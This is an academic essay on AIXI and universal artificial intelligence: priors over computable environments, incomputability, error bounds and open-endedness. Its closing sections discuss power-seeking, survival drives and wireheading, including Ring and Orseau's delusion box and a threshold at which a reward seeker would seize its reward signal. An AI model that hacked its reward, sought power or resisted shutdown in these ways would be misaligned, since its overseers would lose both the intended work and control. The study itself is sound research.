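# All Computable Environments as a Fixed Model of an Open-Ended World

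## Agents, histories and the class of all computable environments

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that act, observe what follows and collect numerical rewards. Most of its methods are based on a model called the Markov decision process (MDP). Before learning begins, the designer of an MDP fixes the sets of states, actions and rewards that the agent will learn within, and specifies how likely each next state and reward is, given the present state and action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the finite version, in which all three sets are finite.

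Such a model describes inventive agents poorly. A person or machine that devises a new tool, founds a firm or drafts a new kind of contract faces situations and choices that the modeller never listed. The modeller can add the missing states afterwards, but the next invention makes the list incomplete again. This gap matters for any prediction about power and resources, because such predictions usually compare the futures open to an agent and so need a set of futures to compare.

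Universal artificial intelligence, a theory that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with the class of all environments that a computer program could generate, rather than a list of the world's states. It assigns each environment a prior probability, and the agent learns from experience which one it is in. AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent that acts best under that prior.

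### The agent and its environment

The agent and environment interact in numbered steps. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set and then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, where $o_t$ is an observation and $r_t$ is a reward. For a robot, the action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess player, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other steps. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

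An environment $\nu$, the counterpart of a policy, gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The product of these probabilities along a history is $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$, the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) adds the condition that percepts may depend on past actions but not on future ones.

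The agent's aim is a high discounted value. With rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights $\gamma_k$ that have a finite sum, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. If each weight is half the one before, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at each of the next two steps and nothing afterwards has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75.

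Under these definitions, what an environment does next can depend on any part of its history. An MDP is the special case in which the next state and reward are independent of the history given the current state and action (*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, 2026). Chess against an opponent who never changes strategy meets this condition, with the board position as the state. Classical physics nearly meets it. The locations of objects at a single moment are not enough to predict their motion, but Hutter (2009) points out in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that the locations at two consecutive moments are.

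In other cases, someone has to find the summary. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, observes that most interesting real-world problems are not finite-state, Markov or even stationary (their rules change over time). His earlier paper describes the search for good states as an art that takes designers considerable effort, and gives the example of a mobile robot with a camera in unknown surroundings. Its designers can think of image features that might be useful, but they cannot know in advance which ones will be.

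### Histories as states

The history itself is a summary that never leaves anything out. If the state at step $t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, the Markov condition holds trivially, because the state already contains the whole past. Hutter calls this choice "always sufficient but not very useful".

Fixing the possible actions and percepts determines the list of states, which are histories, before the agent has done anything. With two actions and four percepts there are eight possible steps, hence $8^t$ histories of length $t$, or about 1.07 billion after ten steps. The set of all finite histories is infinite, but no event can add to it. A new tool is represented as a sequence of actions and percepts that the agent had not gone through before, just as a new novel is a new sequence of existing letters.

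What the agent loses is repetition. Every history is one step longer than the one before it, so the agent never visits a state twice. An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates its environment by counting how often an action in one state led to another, and when states are histories no count ever gets past one. Hutter shows where this appears in the mathematics. The best achievable value of a history satisfies the Bellman equation, here with a constant discount factor $\gamma$ and without the division by $\Gamma_t$:

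$$V^{*}(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a)\,\big[\, r + \gamma V^{*}(h a e)\,\big].$$

In a finite MDP, the states on the right-hand side of each equation come from the same finite set as the state on the left, so the equations form a closed system that a computer can solve. When histories replace states, the right-hand side always involves a longer history than the left, so the equations never form a closed system.

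Having many states is a different problem from never seeing the same state twice. An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory, so its games have at most $256^{128}$ states, a number with more than 300 digits. The state space is still finite, most of it is unreachable, and a player sees the same screens repeatedly. In the history setting, no history repeats, so an agent can learn only if it assumes some structure that connects one history with another. Universal artificial intelligence assumes that a program generates the percepts.

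### The universal class and its prior

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe a computable environment as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine receives the agent's actions one at a time on its input tape, and after each action it runs until it has printed one of finitely many percepts. Because the machine's working memory is unlimited, the rules of the environment can change as it runs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, say that the class of all computable environments includes complex non-stationary environments that contain living intelligences.

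That the actual world belongs to the class is an assumption, though a weak one. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), argues for it on the grounds that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and that a system of finite volume and energy can hold only finite information. Genewein and colleagues describe the underlying conjecture as widely but not universally accepted, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate.

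AIXI works with a slightly larger class. A function is computable if a program can calculate its values to any precision. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce increasing estimates that converge to the right value, even if it never indicates how close they are. Every computable function is lower semicomputable, but not the other way round. The larger class has the advantage that a program can list its members as $\nu_1, \nu_2, \nu_3$ and so on. In what follows, $\mathcal{M}$ stands for this universal class.

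Each member needs a prior weight, and here the theory relies on Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(x)$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a universal Turing machine $U$, that is, a machine which can run every other machine's programs. A string of one million ones is simple because a very short program prints it. A typical random string has no description shorter than itself. For an environment, Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, takes the complexity of its number in the list. The prior weight is

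$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

so each additional bit halves it. Simple environments get more weight, in keeping with Occam's razor, and no environment gets zero.

The prior is awkward because no program can compute $K$ in general and because $K$ depends on the choice of $U$. Changing the machine shifts $K$ by at most a constant, but that constant can matter a good deal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier proofs that AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour with a badly chosen prior.

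The universal mixture $\xi$ is the weighted sum of all the environments:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu .$$

The probability that $\xi$ gives to a run of percepts is the sum of the run's probabilities under each environment, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

Learning consists of conditioning this sum on what has happened. By Bayes' rule the weight of an environment after a history is its prior weight, multiplied by the probability it gave to the percepts actually received, divided by the probability that the mixture gave them:

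$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = \frac{w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})}.$$

In a simplified case with only two environments, A and B, whose complexities differ by three bits, the agent presses a lever and a light comes on. This outcome was unlikely under A but likely under B.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity $K$ | 10 bits | 13 bits |
| Prior weight $2^{-K}$ | 1/1024 | 1/8192 |
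| Share of belief before the press | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Probability of the light | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Share of belief after the press | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Three bits amount to prior odds of 8 to 1 in favour of A. The light was eight times as probable under B, so a single percept makes the odds even. Before the press, the agent expected the light with probability 8/9 × 0.1 + 1/9 × 0.8, or about 0.18. If both environments keep their probabilities for a second press, it now expects the light with probability 0.45, and a second light would put the odds at 8 to 1 in favour of B. If A had given the light a probability of zero, its weight would have dropped to zero permanently. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI's learning as the elimination, in this sense, of programs that contradict the history.

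### AIXI's choice rule

AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture environment $\xi$, which is how *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it. Hutter writes the rule out in a single line, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting. Two shorter formulas, with each observation and reward joined into one percept, amount to the same rule. At step $k$ the agent takes the action

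$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big(r_k + \dots + r_m\big)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \parallel a_{1:m}),$$

where the mixture's weight for a whole lifetime of percepts is

$$\xi(e_{1:m} \parallel a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\, =\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

It is easiest to start with the second formula and then to read the first from the right.

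- $q$ is a program that represents a deterministic environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U(q, a_{1:m})$ is the sequence of percepts that the universal machine prints when it runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- The sum in the second formula adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for every program that reproduces the percepts received so far and then continues with one particular future. The result is the weight of that future under $\xi$. Programs that fail on the actual past contribute nothing, so the formula needs no separate step for learning.
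- $(r_k + \dots + r_m)$ is the total reward the agent would collect in that future.
- Each $\sum_{e_i}$ averages over the percepts that could arrive at step $i$, and each $\max_{a_i}$ picks the best action at step $i$, given everything up to that point. The two alternate because the agent acts, sees what happens, and acts again. Hutter compares this to the way a chess program alternates its own best move with the opponent's replies.
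- $\arg\max$ returns the action that attains the maximum, not the maximum itself.

Deterministic programs are enough here because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, and Leike's thesis notes that the sum over programs and the sum over environments define the same $\xi$.

AIXI's definition implies that no other policy earns more expected reward on average over the class, with each environment weighted by its prior. Genewein and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee the highest reward in every environment. Leike's thesis also proves that for any policy the agent follows, in any environment in the class, the mixture's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability one. This result is on-policy, meaning it covers only the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. If AIXI underestimates some other course of action, it may never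 try it and so never discover the mistake.

### Missing probability, and why no computer can run AIXI

The probabilities that a semimeasure gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, whereas those of an ordinary probability distribution add up to exactly 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example with sequences of zeros and ones, in which the empty sequence is assigned 1 and the sequences "0" and "1" are assigned 1/4 each. Such a shortfall, here 1/2, is called semimeasure loss. It arises naturally from programs, because a program can print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. The probability of that happening is not assigned to any next percept.

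Wyeth and Hutter explain that such programs cannot be excluded from the list because no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures. The class has to include them all, so the mixture $\xi$ is also a semimeasure. Some researchers interpret the lost probability as the agent's chance of dying, others as merely a gap in the prediction.

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is not computable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then someone could write an environment $\mu$ that runs this program and compares its output with the agent's actions. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the two match, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards. It is computable, so it belongs to the class and has a positive prior weight $w_\mu$.

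Now let AIXI act in $\mu$. It follows its own policy, so it receives no reward. The mixture's estimate of the value of this policy converges to the true value, so the value AIXI expects from following this policy tends to zero. But $\mu$ has assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, so its weight never falls below $w_\mu$, and under $\mu$ a deviation would bring the full reward at every later step. The expected value of deviating is therefore always at least $w_\mu$. Eventually the expected value of following the policy drops below $w_\mu$, and AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

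Leike and Hutter show that a weaker form of calculation is still possible for a policy whose value is always within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on such a policy's action, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Scaled-down approximations also run on real machines. Hutter reports one that learned TicTacToe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXI is thus a standard of comparison. Theorems about it concern an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, and how much each theorem applies to anything people can build has to be worked out separately.

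### Power, survival and reward

In the same article, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society. He asks whether it would hack its own reward system, threaten its teacher to get more reward, copy itself, or try to stay alive. He offers tentative answers and admits that many of the questions are essentially unexplored, but adds that they can be analyzed mathematically because AIXI has a complete formal definition.

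An agent wireheads when it takes control of its reward signal or sensors instead of doing the task its designers wanted to encourage. For example, a cleaning robot wireheads if it rewires its reward counter to show the maximum at every step and leaves the floor dirty.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. For example, more money and electricity can help both a machine that proves theorems and a machine that breeds roses, and neither can continue its work after being switched off.

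There are four views on whether agents in this setting would seize power. The first is that reward seekers take control by default. Wyeth and Hutter consider it arguable that AIXI's drive for reward would lead it to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. The second is that an agent's drives depend on its specification, including details such as the sign of the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter cite work by Martin and colleagues in which agents that can receive only negative rewards behave suicidally. The third is that it is possible to design an unambitious agent, one that by its own model of the world has no incentive to gain outside power. The fourth is that the setting omits important considerations. AIXI is not computable, so it is outside the class of worlds it considers, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the further criticism that average performance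 over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to act in this one.

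## Whether a fixed class can hold a world whose options keep growing

All four views assume that a class fixed in advance can represent a world in which people and machines keep inventing things. The argument for this assumption is that what an agent can bring about over many steps can grow without limit, even though what it can do at one step never changes.

### Inventions as untried sequences

AIXI has a fixed set of actions, and an invention is a sequence of those actions whose effects the agent had not yet learned. Similarly, the programmer who wrote the first spreadsheet used ordinary keys in a new order. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, gives playing chess, landing an aeroplane and writing an award-winning novel as problems that fit this format.

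Physical tools also fit a fixed set of actions and percepts. An excavator driver moves tonnes of earth with ordinary hand movements, and a telescope shows new things to the same eyes. A small set of percepts slows the agent down but does not limit what it can eventually observe. With four possible percepts, each one carries two bits, so receiving a photograph of eight million bits takes four million steps. An agent that rebuilt its own sensors or processor would be a harder case, because AIXI's model places that machinery outside the world.

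A keyboard with 26 keys allows 456,976 sequences of four keys and about 209 billion of eight. But an option is a distinguishable future that the agent can bring about, and many sequences may lead to the same one. If the keyboard only prints text that nobody reads, most sequences make no difference to anything else. If one sequence starts a factory that takes typed orders, different sequences afterwards produce different goods. The agent then has many more options, although the set of possible histories has not changed.

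The class of environments also stays fixed, and Legg explains why this is desirable. A learner whose hypotheses cannot explain the evidence has to add new ones and take probability away from the old ones. Both the choice of additions and the redistribution can bias its conclusions. Even regrouping the same possibilities can matter. Suppose a learner gives equal probability to each of its hypotheses about a coin. The fair coin gets 1/3 if the hypotheses are "favours heads", "favours tails" and "fair", but 1/2 if they are only "biased" and "fair". A learner that starts with every computable hypothesis should never need a larger class, so it avoids making these choices midway.

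### The price of an experiment

AIXI will not necessarily try a sequence just because the class contains it. Suppose that each step of AIXI's ordinary work earns one unit of reward, that there is no discounting, and that a certain sequence of four keys might start a useful machine. The environments in which the sequence works have, taken together, 1/1,024 of the weight of those in which it does nothing. Odds of 1 to 1,024 are a probability of 1/1,025. Typing the sequence takes four steps away from ordinary work, so it costs 4 units whether or not the machine starts. If a working machine would pay $P$ units in total, the attempt is worthwhile when

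$$\frac{P}{1025} > 4, \qquad \text{that is, when } P > 4 \times 1025 = 4100 .$$

A machine that adds one unit per step meets this condition only if AIXI has more than 4,100 steps left after the attempt. With 3,000 steps left, AIXI continues its ordinary work, even if the sequence would have started the machine.

Evidence can quickly lower the payoff needed to justify an attempt. Suppose AIXI sees somebody else type the first two keys and a motor begins to hum, which is 100 times as probable if the sequence works as if it does not. The odds that the sequence works rise to 100 to 1,024, and the required payoff falls from 4,100 units to about 45.

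The prior odds also depend on the sequence itself. Odds of 1 to 1,024 correspond to a ten-bit difference in complexity. Specifying an arbitrary sequence among the 456,976 takes about 19 bits, so without other evidence AIXI favours sequences with a pattern, such as the same key pressed four times.

AIXI can also plan a series of experiments. Suppose it knows that exactly one of the 456,976 sequences starts the machine, that all are equally likely, and that the payoff does not shrink with delay. A single attempt on its own is worthwhile only if the payoff exceeds 1,827,904 units. But each failure rules out one sequence, so trying them in turn until the machine starts takes 228,488.5 attempts on average and uses up an average of 913,954 units. The whole search is therefore worthwhile at about half the payoff needed to justify a single attempt on its own.

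Hutter expects AIXI to be highly creative because creative people are often more successful and he considers AIXI the ultimate success-driven agent. He adds that nobody has yet formalised or proved this. The arithmetic supports the narrower claim that AIXI experiments when it believes the expected gain outweighs the reward it gives up.

### A limit on total prediction error

The strongest result in favour of the fixed class concerns prediction. Ray Solomonoff, who developed universal prediction in the 1960s, proved in 1978 that a predictor using the universal mixture makes only a limited amount of error in any computable world. If $\mu$ is the true world, and its probabilities are proper ones that add up to 1, then

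$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{e}\big(\xi(e \mid h_{<t}) - \mu(e \mid h_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu).$$

The inner sum adds the squared differences between the mixture's probability and the true probability for each possible next percept. The outer sum adds the expected value of that total over an unlimited number of steps. If the shortest description of the world is 1,000 bits long, the outer sum is at most about 693. Legg states the theorem for sequences of zeros and ones and counts only the error in the probability of a zero, which halves the bound.

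The proof has three steps:

- At each step, the squared error is at most the expected value of the logarithm of $\mu$'s probability for the next percept divided by $\xi$'s.
- Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so their logarithms add. The total error is therefore at most the expected logarithm of $\mu(e_{1:n})/\xi(e_{1:n})$ for the whole sequence.
- The mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $\xi$ never gives a sequence less than $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The ratio is at most $2^{K(\mu)}$, and its natural logarithm is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

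In a world of zeros and ones, a step at which both estimates are wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the total. The expected number of such steps in a 1,000-bit world is therefore at most about 34,700, even over an infinite run. Random events remain unpredictable. In a world of fair coin tosses, the predictor learns that the probability of heads is 1/2, but it still cannot predict the next toss.

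The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur. A short program can keep a computable world's rules constant for $10^{100}$ steps and then change them, because $10^{100}$ has a short description. A universal predictor that expected the old rules to continue could therefore still make errors after that many steps.

### Inventions that the agent never learns about

The same proof works for an agent that acts, because $\xi$ contains $\mu$ with the same weight whatever the actions are. But the result then holds only on-policy, like the convergence of AIXI's value estimates. Legg notes that problems arise when AIXI itself chooses the actions.

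The agent with 3,000 steps left never types the four keys. The environments in which the sequence works may otherwise be identical to those in which it fails, and in that case no percept the agent receives distinguishes them. Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 1 to 1,024, and as time passes the agent has fewer steps left in which a machine could bring a net gain. AIXI could predict every percept it receives perfectly and still be wrong about the sequence it never tried.

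Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI does not correct such errors out of curiosity, because it gets no extra reward for novelty, as agents do under some learning methods. It explores only when it expects the information to increase its later reward, and it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same gap in AIXI's beliefs about its own death. Its estimate of the probability of dying at the next step tends to zero along the history it lives through, but can stay high for actions it never takes.

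A novelty bonus would lead AIXI to try more action sequences, including some whose effects it could not undo. Without the bonus, its choices depend on the options it believes it has, which may permanently differ from those its environment offers.

### Open-endedness relative to an observer

Inventive worlds seem to go on surprising people, whereas a computable world can cause a universal predictor only a limited amount of error. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition of open-endedness under which both can be true. It applies to a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as research papers or aircraft designs, and to an observer who tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. The system is open-ended for that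 observer if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that if an observer stops learning at time $t$, there is always a less predictable artifact still to come. Learnability means that each additional artifact the observer studies makes later ones easier to predict.

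A television showing random noise fails the first condition because a viewer eventually learns the distribution of the noise, after which nothing is new. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new distributions, it fails the second because the viewer cannot predict the next distribution from the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs and a superintelligent alien finds nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and instructive.

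The same holds for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Hughes and colleagues consider an oracle that already knows the perfect strategy and tries to predict how well each version of the program will do against that strategy. No version is novel to the oracle, but an average human player eventually finds the program's style too strange to learn from.

A universal predictor resembles the oracle, which suggests that a deterministic computable world will eventually stop surprising the predictor but stay open-ended for observers with limited memory and computing power. This claim is inferred from the error bound and the definition of open-endedness. Neither Legg nor Hughes and colleagues prove it, and both parts need some qualification.

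For the first half, take a deterministic world of complexity $K$. The mixture $\xi$ assigns its percept sequence a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, however long the sequence becomes. This probability is the product of the probabilities $\xi$ assigned to each percept in turn, so at most $K$ of them can have been 1/2 or lower. For a world of 1,000 bits, that is at most 1,000 percepts. Because the product never falls below $2^{-K}$, the probability $\xi$ assigns to the entire remaining sequence also approaches 1 as percepts accumulate.

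However, the definition of novelty does not quite rule out such a world. It requires the error to keep increasing with distance but sets no minimum size for the increases, so infinitely many ever smaller increases could satisfy it. If it did set a minimum, the world would fail the test for this observer, because standard measures of the observer's error have a ceiling.

The second half holds only for a limited time. An observer with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible memory states, so it cannot improve its prediction of a distant artifact more than 1,023 times in a row. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia reader whose memory is full. The reader forgets what a derivative is and then finds an article on the chain rule harder to follow, so learnability fails. They therefore distinguish systems that are open-ended forever from systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon.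 One of their examples is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. A human observer would see novel abilities for about a month before they level off. A society can extend its horizon by compressing what it knows into a form that its collective memory can keep.

Hughes and colleagues add that observers whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff's would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. If the inference above is right, these observers would agree that deterministic computable worlds are not open-ended, apart from the ever smaller increases that the definition permits.

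An agent can still have many options when nothing in its world surprises it anymore. Someone who knows what each of the 456,976 key sequences does can use any of them deliberately, while someone who knows only three can plan with only those three. For predictions about power, the number of futures an agent can reach on purpose matters more than how often the world surprises it.

### Possibilities that nobody can list in advance

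Some researchers who study evolution reject the idea of a fixed set of possibilities. In physics, a phase space is the set of all possible states of a system. For a planet, it contains every combination of position and momentum. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) describes the standard procedure, in which physicists choose the variables, state the laws of motion, define the boundary conditions and the starting state, and then calculate the system's path. This procedure works only if they can specify the phase space beforehand.

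Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that nobody can do this for evolution, because "we do not even know what 'can' happen". Their main example is the swim bladder, whose ratio of air to water keeps a fish at a constant depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish, after water got into some of them. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them, although natural selection had not produced them as a place to live. Biologists could not list every such change of use open to humans over the next three million years, and would have no way of knowing when the list was complete.

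Adding variables does not by itself cause this difficulty. Longo and colleagues point out that physicists can handle a gas whose number of particles varies, because they know in advance what kind of thing a new particle is. Hearing, by contrast, was a new kind of function, which became possible when jaw bones turned into the bones of the middle ear. Longo and colleagues call the possible uses of a body part "indefinite and unorderable" and conclude that no algorithm can list them.

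Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply the argument to artificial intelligence. An affordance is an opportunity for action that an object offers, such as using a brick to hold a door open. They argue that nobody can list an object's uses beforehand, that algorithms therefore cannot deal with affordances, and that only organisms can exploit new ones. They conclude that current, algorithmic AI research cannot achieve artificial general intelligence.

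Defenders of the universal class can reply that AIXI needs only the list of programs, each of which assigns probabilities to percepts, and not a list of uses. "Buoyancy" is a biologist's term for a pattern in what happens to a fish. Water in a fish's lung affected how the fish floated before anyone had the term, and a program that simulates the water and the fish can reproduce the effect without containing the word. Longo and colleagues themselves describe "indefinite" and "unorderable" as epistemic notions, meaning that they concern our knowledge and descriptions. They allow that scientists may propose phase spaces and orderings locally, where these help make nature intelligible.

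The dispute runs together several claims about a world, and only one of them would place it outside the universal class.

| Claim | Example | Outside the class? |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot name every future use in advance | New uses for a fish's lung | No |
| No algorithm can answer every question about what will eventually appear | The Game of Life | No |
| No program can calculate the probability of the next percept | Physics that no computer can simulate | Yes |

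The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. A computer can calculate each step from the previous one, but no algorithm can determine, for every pair of patterns, whether the first will ever develop into the second. So a world can be computable at every step even though no algorithm can answer every question about what will eventually appear in it.

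Chance does not put a world outside the class either. Longo and colleagues stress that some mutations are random quantum events, but they also note that Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, determines how the probabilities of such events change over time. The universal class includes environments that produce percepts at random, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. To show that evolution falls outside the class, the critics would need to show that no program can calculate its probabilities, and the fact that nobody can list the uses of a lung does not show that.

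Their argument works better against models whose options come from a human-written list of uses. A planner whose model lists a brick only as building material will not use it as a doorstop. Finite MDPs have the same weakness whenever their states leave out properties that a later invention depends on.

The stronger claim, that only organisms can exploit new affordances, does not follow from the impossibility of listing them. Lungfish exploited new affordances without a list, and a program that varies its actions and keeps those that work could also find a use that nobody had named. Genewein and colleagues (2026) mention AI systems that have found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and improved the design of production chips. These results show that algorithms can produce useful things that people had not specified, but they are weaker evidence about affordances in general because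 the problems came with clear criteria of success.

Two further points in this debate do not bear on the universal class. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, which algorithms do not. AIXI does not choose its goal, since its rewards come from outside, but an agent with a given goal can still discover new means to it. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* disputes the related claim that a machine's actions do not arise from the history of its internal organisation. The commenter takes that history to mean memory, which language models have in their trained weights and in the text they are processing. The comment would also apply to AIXI, which bases each action on its entire history, but it does not address whether anyone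 can list an object's uses.

### Worlds much larger than the agent

Another objection is that even if the class contains the actual world, this may not help a small agent much. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), propose that in many learning problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't perceive the full state of the world or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations.

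If a traveller's notebook has room for 100 facts and the country has a million towns, the traveller does best to record facts about nearby towns and erase them after moving on. The best contents of the notebook can then change every week even if the country stays the same. Similarly, a small agent may have to keep learning in a world whose rules are constant. But Hughes and colleagues point out that an agent that never stops learning might only cycle through the same set of strategies, as the traveller would by touring the same ten towns.

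AIXI avoids these problems because it remembers its whole history and weighs every program in the class. The limit of 693 on total error in a 1,000-bit world depends on that ability. A small agent may never consider the program that describes its world, or may lack the memory to run it. The hypothesis is compatible with every theorem about AIXI, but it is a reason not to apply those theorems directly to machines that people can build. An agent that is part of the world is even less likely to hold a complete model of it.

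Defenders of the theory can answer that real systems approach AIXI as a limit. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each steady gain in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that training a very large model to predict internet text can count as a limited approximation of universal prediction. They acknowledge that present models still have clear weaknesses in continual learning and very long tasks, which are the abilities an agent in a big world would need most.

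Limited computing power also changes what invention involves. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so if it were certain of the rules of chess and of how its opponent plays, it would immediately know the best opening. An invention can remain unknown to AIXI only because it is unsure which environment it is in. A real agent can also miss an invention whose workings follow entirely from facts it already has, which is why a person with the same information about chess can spend a lifetime discovering new openings.

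## Wireheading and survival in reward-seeking universal agents

For an agent that maximises reward, no device could be more useful than one that sets the reward directly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what AIXI-like agents would do with such a device, which they called the delusion box.

### The delusion box

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The inner environment produces a percept, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program copies the percept unchanged, but the agent can replace the program with one that always outputs a reward of 1.

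The agent does not know beforehand that its actions have two parts. A world with a box is a computable environment, so the universal class already contains it, and the agent learns about the box as it learns about anything else. Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any unintended shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Shortcuts can also be much cruder. If a designer who wants a robot to explore rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, the robot would soon learn to do both by turning in circles. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) later classified the ways wireheading can occur when parts of an agent belong to its environment.

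### Four agents with access to the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that choose actions as AIXI does, using a prior $\rho$ over computable environments. The agents differ in their utility functions and in which future steps they take into account. The reinforcement-learning agent is AIXI when $\rho$ is the universal mixture.

| Agent | Utility after history $h$ | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
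| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its percepts show that it has reached the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, minus the prior weight of all environments that fit the history | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

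**The reinforcement-learning agent** programs the box to print a reward of 1. Suppose it believes with probability $P$ that a box exists, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Ordinary work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that it pays the full 1 in worlds without a box. The agent therefore turns to the box at the latest when

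$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \qquad \text{that is, when } P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If ordinary work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, the threshold is about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for $P$ to rise as high as the argument requires, but AIXI does not always explore that much. If the four keys in the earlier example switched on a delusion box, an agent that judged that the experiment would lose too much reward would never type them, so it would never wirehead. The argument applies to reward seekers that have found a box or have strong evidence of one.

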